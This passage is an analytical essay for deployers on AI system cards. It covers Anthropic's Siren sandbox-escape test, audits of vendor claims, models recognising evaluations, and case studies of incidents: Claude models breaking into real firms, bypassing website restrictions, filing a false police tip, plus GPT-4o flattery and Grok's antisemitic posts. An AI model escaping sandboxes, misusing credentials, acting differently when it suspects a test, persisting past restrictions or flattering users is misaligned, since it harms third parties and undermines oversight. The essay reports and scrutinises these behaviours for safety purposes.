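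The figures probably come from Siren, a test that O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, on Anthropic's safeguards blog, two weeks after the model's release. Siren gives a model a routine task in a weakened sandbox and places something outside that would help with the task. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (Yang Liang 杨亮, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, gives more details. Anthropic built 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, and enclosed the sandboxes in a second, hardened one to protect real systems. The task descriptions include pressures such as urgency, but none asks the model to leave the sandbox or gives it permission to use what lies outside. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

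The rate Siren reports depends on which of its three measures is used. They count how often a model reaches outside the sandbox or tries to, how often it uses something it finds there, and how often it does so without reasonable grounds for thinking it has permission, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest Claude models reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios and committed misaligned use in 0.6–1.6%. The 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 falls between the two ranges, as expected if it counts all use of outside files and credentials.

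So a vendor could truthfully say that the same model reaches outside its sandbox in at least a fifth of scenarios, or that it misuses what it finds in no more than about one in 60. Faisal considers the numbers more reassuring than the headline about escapes suggests, but that depends on the deployer. For a deployer worried that an agent will spend money with somebody else's credentials, the rate of misaligned use is the right measure. The rate of reaching outside is more relevant if the files outside the sandbox are medical records, because the harm may already have occurred once the agent has opened them.

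Misaligned use has fallen quickly. Yang reports rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, before the drop to 1.6% or less. Anthropic's researchers think training on respecting boundaries may have helped, but they don't know what else contributed. This uncertainty matters to deployers because a model that has specifically learned to respect sandboxes may not have become more careful about refund limits.

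### What a deployer can infer from 3.1%

The model seems to sometimes use things outside its sandbox without being asked. Deployers should therefore assume that a flaw in their own sandbox will matter, and keep passwords and customer records out of the agent's reach even where it has no reason to look for them.

The deployer can also infer that Mythos 5.2 is much safer than Mythos 5 in this respect, since the rate fell by a factor of more than 12. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is too small to be a good reason for choosing one over the other. If each model faced about 1,700 scenarios, 3.1% is about 53 scenarios and 3.3% is about 56, and chance alone could easily move either count by seven.

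The result doesn't mean that the agent will misuse something in 3.1% of the deployer's tasks. Every scenario in the test contained both a flaw and a temptation, while most real tasks probably contain neither. A rough estimate for live use needs two numbers:

chance of outside use per task = (share of tasks with a flaw and a temptation) × (rate of outside use in such tasks)

If one task in 500 offered an opening of this kind and the test rate carried over exactly, Mythos 5.2 would use something from outside about once in 16,000 tasks, and Mythos 5 about once in 1,300. Anthropic's test measures only how often a model uses something from outside when it has such an opening. The deployer has to estimate from its own systems what share of tasks offer one, and it may be badly wrong about how many flaws those systems have.

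A model's rate of misbehavior can be much higher in tests than in live use. Mythos 5.1 committed misaligned use in 12.7% of Siren's scenarios, while Anthropic's monitoring found it working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The two measures cover slightly different behavior, but much of the gap surely arises because Anthropic chose the scenarios to tempt the model, whereas the completions came from ordinary work. A vendor could make its model look better by publishing only the smaller number. Anthropic published both, though in different documents almost three months apart.

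The 3.1% figure is also not an upper limit for tasks that do offer a temptation, because real pressures may be stronger than those in the test and evaluation awareness may have improved the model's behavior. The shop's agent also works with an order database and a payment tool, and it could split a refund to dodge a limit without leaving a sandbox. A model that respects one kind of boundary is probably somewhat more likely to respect the other, but Siren didn't test that.

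The shop would probably not be using Mythos 5.2, because organisations have to apply for access to it. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards target people with bad intentions and probably make little difference to what a refund agent does on its own initiative, so the Mythos result seems a fair guide to Fable.

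Siren's findings about instructions may be its most useful part for deployers. When the instructions described the sandbox and its limits, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked a permission, models reached outside the sandbox 68–96% less often. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less. Anthropic also gave models a tool for reporting flaws and automatically checked their commands before they ran. Yang reports that with all of these measures together, five models committed no misaligned use and Mythos 5 committed it in 0.1% of scenarios. Anthropic cautions that these measures do not replace fixing the sandbox.

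The furniture shop could easily apply this idea by stating in its instructions that $100 is the limit per order, however many payments the agent makes, and that the agent should stop and tell a manager if a customer is owed more. The shop would still need the cap in its payment software, because even a 96% reduction leaves some cases.

### A rate beside a generic sentence

On September 9, 2026, six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests. OpenAI now cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This is true, and OpenAI deserves some credit for adding it, but it applies equally to every tested model.

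In a weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. This finding could help a company that runs an agent on the older model decide whether to upgrade. If its agent met 100 exploitable flaws a year, each misuse cost $500 to clean up, and the test rates carried over, misuse would cost $19,500 a year with the old model and $1,550 with the new one, a saving of $17,950. If retesting its software for the new model cost $5,000, the company should upgrade, even if the real saving were only a third as large.

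OpenAI's sentence can't help with that decision because it applies to both the old model and the new one. An overconfident manager who read it might keep some human checks, but wouldn't learn which actions to check or how often. OpenAI's finding that Astra is "significantly less likely" to make unauthorized transactions is more useful than the general caution because it identifies a specific behavior and which model is better, but a company still wouldn't know whether the improvement was worth $5,000.

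### Why the cards are hard to compare

A deployer choosing between vendors would ideally compare their cards. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried something like this in September in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, written for Free Systems, a publication that covers AI. They gathered roughly 476,000 words across 22 model and system cards, along with release pages and evaluation reports, and tried to fit the most useful parts onto trading cards.

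The system cards in Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 models, average about 30,700 words, which takes more than two hours to read at an ordinary pace. Anthropic's are the longest on average. OpenAI's longest is Astra's, listed at 28,000 words.

The Fable 5 card runs to 319 pages. The contents list for the Mythos 5.1 card runs to page 210, with 49 pages on alignment and 40 on capabilities. A reader could use that list to go straight to the about two pages on misleading users, but only if they knew what to look for. Section numbers also change between releases. Reports from early use of the model are in section 6.2 of the Mythos 5.1 card and in section 6.3 of its successor, according to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

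Vendors also run different tests. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards report dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. Even when two vendors use the same benchmark, they may give the model different tools or select different tasks. Campsie and colleagues add that claims about alignment, such as OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model", are much harder to compare than coding or mathematics scores. On misbehavior, the Astra overview and the Mythos 5.1 summary compare each model only with others from the same company, so they help a customer decide whether to upgrade but offer little help in deciding whether to switch vendors.

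OpenAI warns that safety scores from its previous system cards are generally not comparable with those in its latest card, because it changes its policies, graders and data. Even the scores for older models in the new card may come from later versions of those models. A careful reader would compare only scores from the same table.

Some conclusions in system cards rest on earlier documents. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low", up from "very low", and refers readers to its August risk report for the reasons. The card's section on alignment risk is an update to that report, so readers need both documents to follow the whole argument.

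The cards also change after publication. Two days after releasing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected several charts that had labelled Fable as Mythos. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September 2026. On September 9 it removed a chart comparing models, to reduce confusion, and on September 22 it noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and put Astra's new results in an appendix. Both companies list their changes at the front of the card, but two people who quote "the Astra card" may still be quoting different results. A deployer that relies on a figure should record the date of the version it came from.

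Vendors sometimes publish a card late or not at all. In 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing its model card, and xAI published one for Grok 4 about six weeks after release. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That distinction might matter very little to a deployer, since a cheaper, weaker model can also issue refunds it shouldn't.

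The record has improved since then. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. But even a system card published promptly may leave out important results. Anthropic published the full Siren results 15 days after it launched Mythos 5.2, so businesses that switched to the model on launch day didn't have them.

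## Can a reader check what the documents claim?

A business that switched to Mythos 5.2 because of the 3.1% sandbox figure trusted Anthropic, which chose the scenarios, ran the test and decided what counted as use of outside files. Vendors produce most numbers in system cards the same way. A vendor could get a perfect score on an auditor's completeness checklist with figures that nobody else can reproduce.

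### Two audits of individual claims

Two researchers presented audits of this problem at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined whether an outsider could validate vendors' claims using only the information released with them. It applied a six-part reproducibility test to 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable.

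The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and no access to the test's context. The GPT-6 Astra card, which wasn't part of the audit, has similar problems. OpenAI describes harmful actions as "significantly less likely", which is ambiguous, and outsiders can't rerun the comparison on internal coding tasks without those tasks.

The 79% of claims that fail Chaudhury's test could still be true, but readers have to take them at least partly on trust.

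Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, rated a larger set of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on many vendors' models. Mahule used a three-point scale aligned with the OECD's policy work on AI, and rated 38.1% of the claims as well supported, 20.1% as unsubstantiated and the rest in between. Safety claims did worst, with only 26.3% rated well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

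The two headline figures aren't comparable, because being able to repeat a result is a stricter requirement than finding decent support for it. Neither is a precise estimate for the whole industry. Even if Chaudhury had drawn the 61 claims at random, 13 successes would fit a true rate from about 13% to 33%. The real uncertainty is larger, because about four claims came from each document, and claims in the same document probably share its faults. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, which seems right.

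Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% around the 38.1%. It comes from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing samples from the 412 claims to see how much the result varies. The range accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for how the rater interpreted "well supported".

The ratings in both papers probably depend a lot on the rater's judgement. Each paper has a single author, and neither abstract mentions a second rater. Two scorers for the Foundation Model Transparency Index disagreed about one time in ten, even though its indicators are yes-or-no, and rating degrees of support leaves more room for disagreement.

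The 38.1% figure covers both model cards, which vendors or other developers write, and HELM's reports, which outside evaluators write. If HELM's claims are better supported, as seems likely, the figure for model cards alone would be lower.

The gap between safety claims and the rest is probably more reliable than either percentage, because a strict or lenient rater would shift both. But the published percentages are consistent with as few as 57 safety claims, and with so few, chance could explain much of the gap.

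A much larger dataset supports the same conclusion for test scores in general. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt wording or maximum answer length. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same test, the outsiders' records included 16.6% of these settings and the developers' records included none.

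Repeating a test is worthwhile because the result often changes. In the study, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A different prompt or subset of questions can change a score, so these differences needn't involve cheating. For example, Reuel and colleagues found that a score of 0.994 reported for GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH covered only one part of a 500-question version.

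These figures cover all kinds of benchmarks. The data come from a community repository, so an empty field may mean that nobody copied over a setting that the vendor had published elsewhere.

### Who ran the test, and with what access

A reader who has all the settings may still not know who ran the test, how long they had or who paid them. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, looked for this kind of context in 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025. Developers wrote some of the reports and outside evaluators wrote others. The researchers scored each report on nine topics, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account:

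| Topic | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the evaluation | 1.30 |
| What the evaluation covered | 1.25 |
| Procedure | 1.15 |
| Reasons for choosing the method | 1.10 |
| Review and corrections | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection, payment and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

Only seven of the 20 reports specified the evaluators' resources, such as their level of access to the model, computing power or time. Without these details, a finding of no serious problems is hard to interpret. An evaluator with two days and the ordinary public version of a model may miss problems that another would find with a month and a version without safeguards.

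Only three of the 20 reports covered how the developer selected or contracted the people involved, and those mostly described people hired as a human comparison group, not the evaluators. None specified what would make its results obsolete, such as a substantial update to the model, which a deployer would want to know if its vendor updates the model every few months.

Outside evaluators did not clearly score higher than vendors. METR's three reports each averaged between 0.78 and 0.89, about the same as Anthropic's card for Claude 3 (0.78) and OpenAI's for o1 (0.89). Google's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so a document's vendor did not reliably predict its score either.

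The scores measure only how thoroughly a report describes the evaluation. A report could get the top score for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that their scale is coarse and that a fuller report doesn't guarantee accurate information.

Some of this has improved. METR's contribution to the Mythos 5.2 card opens with a note on payment and editing rights. METR also says it worked from API access and some information from Anthropic, and that its observations date from September 23, almost seven weeks before publication. A reader can therefore tell that the evaluation was fairly shallow and slightly old.

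### Simula's objections to the Mythos 5 card

The Norwegian research centre Simula examined a single card in more depth. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a 2026 review that compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers assessed the documentation and did not test the models. Customers couldn't test the models when Simula published the summary, because Anthropic had shut both down worldwide to comply with a US export control order.

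Simula's main objection is that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or its own evaluation methods. Others need very large computing budgets, or configurations that Anthropic doesn't offer to customers.

The reviewers also think Anthropic made the model look safer than the evidence warranted. In tests included in the card, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula explains that this means working against attempts to evaluate the model's own behavior. Mythos 5 and its safeguards were also worse at blocking malicious instructions hidden in outside content, and the model had become worse at handling self-harm risks. Simula objects that Anthropic reported these results without emphasis,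 under a reassuring headline.

Anthropic did disclose these results, and Simula learned of them from the card. The complaint is about emphasis, and it still seems fair, because few people will read the whole card, and a shop whose agent reads customers' emails would want to know that resistance to hidden instructions had declined. The sevenfold increase is harder to use, because it could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

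Two further objections concern information that Anthropic withheld. It stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data and inflate its scores. It also added a safeguard that reduces performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to the user. A customer who reran a test from the card and got a lower score might not be able to tell whether Anthropic had overstated the result or the safeguard had reduced performance.

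Simula credits Anthropic with publishing more than OpenAI and Google on contamination and on comparisons with competitors' models. The objection about contamination could still hold, because Anthropic could disclose less than it used to and still disclose more than its rivals. The reviewers found similar safety declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and consider most of the problems common to the industry. Their summary includes no response from Anthropic.

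The critics of AI documentation are a fairly small group. Michael Riegler, who led Simula's review, also co-wrote *Evaluation Cards*, and Anka Reuel worked on both *Evaluation Cards* and *Audit Cards*. The agreement among these studies is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if different people had written each one.

### What METR could see

Simula worked from public documents. METR has also read private versions of Anthropic's reports, so it can compare them with the published ones.

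Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. METR was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

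The August 2026 risk report is the clearest case of a gap between the two versions. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

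In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The sentence in the public report was true, since 1.97 is less than two, and Anthropic had some reason to think the real figure was lower. But few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two, or that the company thought it might already be higher. Only someone with both the public and nonpublic versions of the report could have discovered this.

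The furniture shop has no particular stake in how fast Anthropic's research is going, but a vendor could just as easily oversimplify a finding about misbehavior. The evidence from August on misbehavior findings is mildly encouraging. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version of Anthropic's report to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks. However, they describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the report, so they couldn't check the underlying data.

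METR had much better access for its study of Anthropic's research speed. From August 12 to October 29, it interviewed staff and received internal training metrics and test scores for unreleased models, but it could not try those models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

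The public evidence is much weaker than the conclusion. In METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, progress was about 1.9 times its earlier rate, but under other assumptions the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A reader with only this analysis couldn't rule out that progress had barely sped up. METR had more evidence than this, and it acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

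The agreement did allow METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Redactions don't always matter this much. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

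Anthropic's reason for the redactions is that the details are commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. The company repeated this reason on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter to a UK parliamentary committee that had asked about the redactions. White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, declined to provide the unredacted report. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

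This explanation is plausible. Detailed evidence about what speeds up AI research would help rivals, so anyone who worries about the pace of AI has a reason to keep that evidence private. But a company that cared only about keeping its lead would redact the same material, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

Public agencies may not be able to check vendors' claims for readers any time soon. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which covers training data disclosures, argues that existing privacy and consumer agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading disclosures. It recommends that lawmakers require unverifiable disclosures only if they also create a process for checking them.

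### When the model suspects a test

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what a developer claims, what it tested and why the test supports the claim. The last question can remain unanswered even if the vendor hides nothing. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, an outsider who reruns the test exactly will get the same misleading result.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 was 43%, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

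These figures can both be right, because AISI and Anthropic used different scenarios and counted different things. AISI counted cases in which the model considered the possibility of a test. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on how much awareness of a possible test affected what the model did. Anthropic counted only scores of 6 or more, which required a link to a concrete choice.

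Some invented numbers show how much this could matter to the shop. Suppose its agent breaks the refund limit in 2% of test cases. That rate is a mixture:

test rate = (share of cases with suspicion × rate when suspicious) + (share without suspicion × rate when not suspicious)

If suspecting a test doesn't change the agent's behavior, its violation rate in live use could also be 2%. But if the agent never breaks the limit when it suspects a test, all the violations come from the cases where it isn't suspicious. If it is suspicious in 43% of cases, the violation rate in the other 57% is about 3.5%. If it is suspicious in 96% of cases, the rate in the remaining 4% is 50%.

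A vendor could honestly publish the 2% in all three situations. The 50% is an extreme case, and a shop would soon notice an agent that broke the limit half the time. But the calculation shows why cheema wants Anthropic to report how much suspicion changes the behavior, as well as how common suspicion is. A vendor could try to estimate that change by looking only at cases without suspicion, but at a suspicion rate of 96% these are just four in every hundred, and they may be unusual in other ways.

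A vendor can also excuse a bad result by saying the model misbehaved because it thought nothing was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an AISI security test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When they recreated the situation, the model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

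Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right for deployers, because an agent that wrongly decides a customer is fictional can do as much damage as one that doesn't care about the customer.

OpenAI has the same problem. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs agents that search for misbehavior. A model can recognize a test from inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses. The shop's two-week trial could easily have this flaw if every order came from "Test Customer", so copies of real past orders would be better.

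Monitoring live use avoids some of these difficulties, but AISI warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Monitors commonly review an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. The shop can compare what the agent tells customers about refunds with the payment records, which is one check that doesn't depend on the reasoning.

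## Did the documents warn of failures that later happened?

A deployer who can't rerun a vendor's tests can still check the vendor's record. After a model fails in public, anyone can search the documents that existed at the time for a warning.

This section roughly compares five failures from 2025 and 2026 with the vendors' earlier warnings. A warning counts as specific and measured if the vendor named the behavior and published a rate for it, generic if the wording would fit most models, and absent if the vendor published nothing on the subject.

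| Failure | Earlier warning | Time until the first public account |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flattered its users after an update, April 2025 | Absent | 5 days |
| Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, July 2025 | Absent | Same day, with an explanation 4 days later |
| Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, from January 2026 | Specific and measured for milder behavior, absent for break-ins | 7 to 8 months for the oldest case |
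| Claude models worked around restrictions on real websites, reported October 2026 | Specific and measured for at least two models | Unclear |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip, July 2026 | Apparently absent | 83 days |

None of the five failures fits neatly into the generic class, because vendors had published either something specific about the behavior or nothing useful about it.

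### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

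Before release, OpenAI's model did well on sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some staff who tried it by hand felt that its behavior was slightly off. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users. None of the tests before release tracked flattery, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behavior discouraged it. The company released the model because of the users' reaction, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

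There was no earlier warning about flattery, and there might not have been one even if OpenAI had tested for it. OpenAI published system cards only for big launches, and GPT-4o's card dated from August 2024. Smaller updates got release notes, which OpenAI admits contained too little about what had changed. By the time of the flattery episode, OpenAI had made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT without changing its name, so a deployer who consulted the card in April 2025 was reading about an older model.

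OpenAI's main failure here was not testing for the problem, but it also knew that some testers were uneasy and did not publish that. If it had mentioned in the release notes that some testers found the new personality odd, a business would have had a reason to check its own use of the model. The furniture shop would probably not have been affected by this update if it ran a fixed version of GPT-4o, because the change was to ChatGPT. This whole account comes from OpenAI, which has an obvious reason to prefer admitting that it didn't test for the problem to admitting that it knew. The account still seems fairly credible, since the company volunteered that it had overruled its own testers.

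OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday, April 27, changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. On Tuesday it published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributing the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called that first statement "relatively thin" but was delighted with the much fuller account of May 2.

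In the fuller account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a release, and to explain known limitations even for small updates. It added a flattery test to its next major system card, for GPT-5, in August 2025. But the summary of the GPT-6 Astra card again omits flattery.

### Grok had no card to consult

On July 8, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and praised Adolf Hitler. xAI acknowledged the posts the same day. In an apology on July 12, it blamed a code change that had exposed Grok to outdated instructions for 16 hours. They included instructions to Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. xAI said the underlying language model was not the cause.

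xAI had not published a system card for Grok 3, its main model at the time and the one for which it received its zeros in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It had published a draft risk management framework in February 2025, but this mostly covered misuse for weapons and loss of control. The company launched Grok 4 on July 9, the day after the posts, also without a system card at first.

xAI did publish some of Grok's instructions, which many vendors don't do. It had started in May 2025, after Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations and xAI traced this to an unauthorized change in its instructions. So the company knew two months before the July episode that a few lines of text could make Grok behave very badly. Publishing the instructions let outsiders see what xAI was asking for, but not what Grok would do in response.

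Outsiders can't tell whether xAI never tested Grok 3 for this behavior or tested it and didn't publish the results. xAI also had no model card to amend afterwards, so it removed the old code and published new instructions.

If xAI's explanation is right, a card covering only the model might not have predicted these posts. But deployers write instructions too, and a shop that tells its agent to match each customer's tone would want to know how the model responds to a racist customer. A vendor could easily test this and publish how often the model makes racist remarks in return.

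### Break-ins during security tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting two days later, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. It tried to notify the three affected organisations on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

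In each case the model was doing a hacking exercise against a fictional target, with no stated limits on where it could look. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the target and got into a database. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third company and stopped once it concluded its target was real.

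In its September assessment, Anthropic attributes the incidents to two faults: interpreting evidence to justify continuing, and pursuing tasks recklessly. It had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had searched for users' credentials, and Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical.

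Some of these warnings included numbers. According to hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview card in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In coding tests where the testers supplied the opening, it behaved destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also warned early customers about running the model without monitoring.

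The warning was roughly right about how rare such failures would be. The three incidents took up six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic first searched, or about one in 23,500. One run contains many completions, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the one in the warning. Readers could not have guessed how severe the incidents would be, because few people who read about price-fixing in a simulation would conclude that the model might attack a real company.

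The price-fixing example also came too late to warn anyone before the Mythos 5 incident. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a card from June 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the break-ins happened in testing before deployment. The card could at most have warned customers who started using the model afterwards.

The earlier documents contained nothing about the break-ins themselves, because Anthropic had not tested for them. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never run a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

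The fourth incident, which Anthropic's first search missed, involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. In February, Anthropic published a risk report on that model, and NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* highlighted the company's admission that Opus 4.6 had sent emails without permission. By then, Anthropic's files already contained a record of an early version breaking into other organisations' systems, but nobody had noticed it. This differs from never testing for a behavior or choosing to withhold a result, but in each case deployers get no warning.

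### A first account that needed correcting

Anthropic's July account of the incidents was itself a disclosure document. In it, the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated. Six weeks later, in September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and conceded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

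The correction rests partly on an experiment in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured in July because the research model stopped by itself. When researchers reran that model's transcript, it kept attacking in most attempts, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

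Deployers now have a warning with measured rates. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. It also thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for a cyberattack. Anthropic published the figures in a post on its website, so deployers who read only the original Mythos 5 card could easily miss them.

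The UK's AISI, an outside tester, found worse behavior when it gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise and deliberately left the internet connected. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its report on August 4, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on October 23. The difference between one run in five and one in 23,500 probably has a lot to do with how often the model had an open route to the internet and a reason to use it. A deployer who had seen only one of these rates could have badly misjudged the risk in the other setting.

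### Real websites and a false tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described another set of failures. Claude models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee requirement protecting some data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than the break-ins.

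Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Deployers had fair warning of this, because Anthropic had published how often both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 worked around restrictions. A furniture shop that took the warning seriously would already have put a hard cap on refunds. But Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in those organisations' systems. These omissions make it harder to match each action with a model and its card.

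The most widely reported case fits the label less well. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise that required it to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form as someone who might have information. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them from the website.

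The model doesn't seem to have faced any restriction, so a rate for working around restrictions would not have covered this failure. The shop would want a test of whether an agent stops before it submits a form with real consequences. The known warnings about Haiku 4.5 don't include one. Anthropic may have run such a test and left it out, or never thought of it, and the available evidence doesn't show which.

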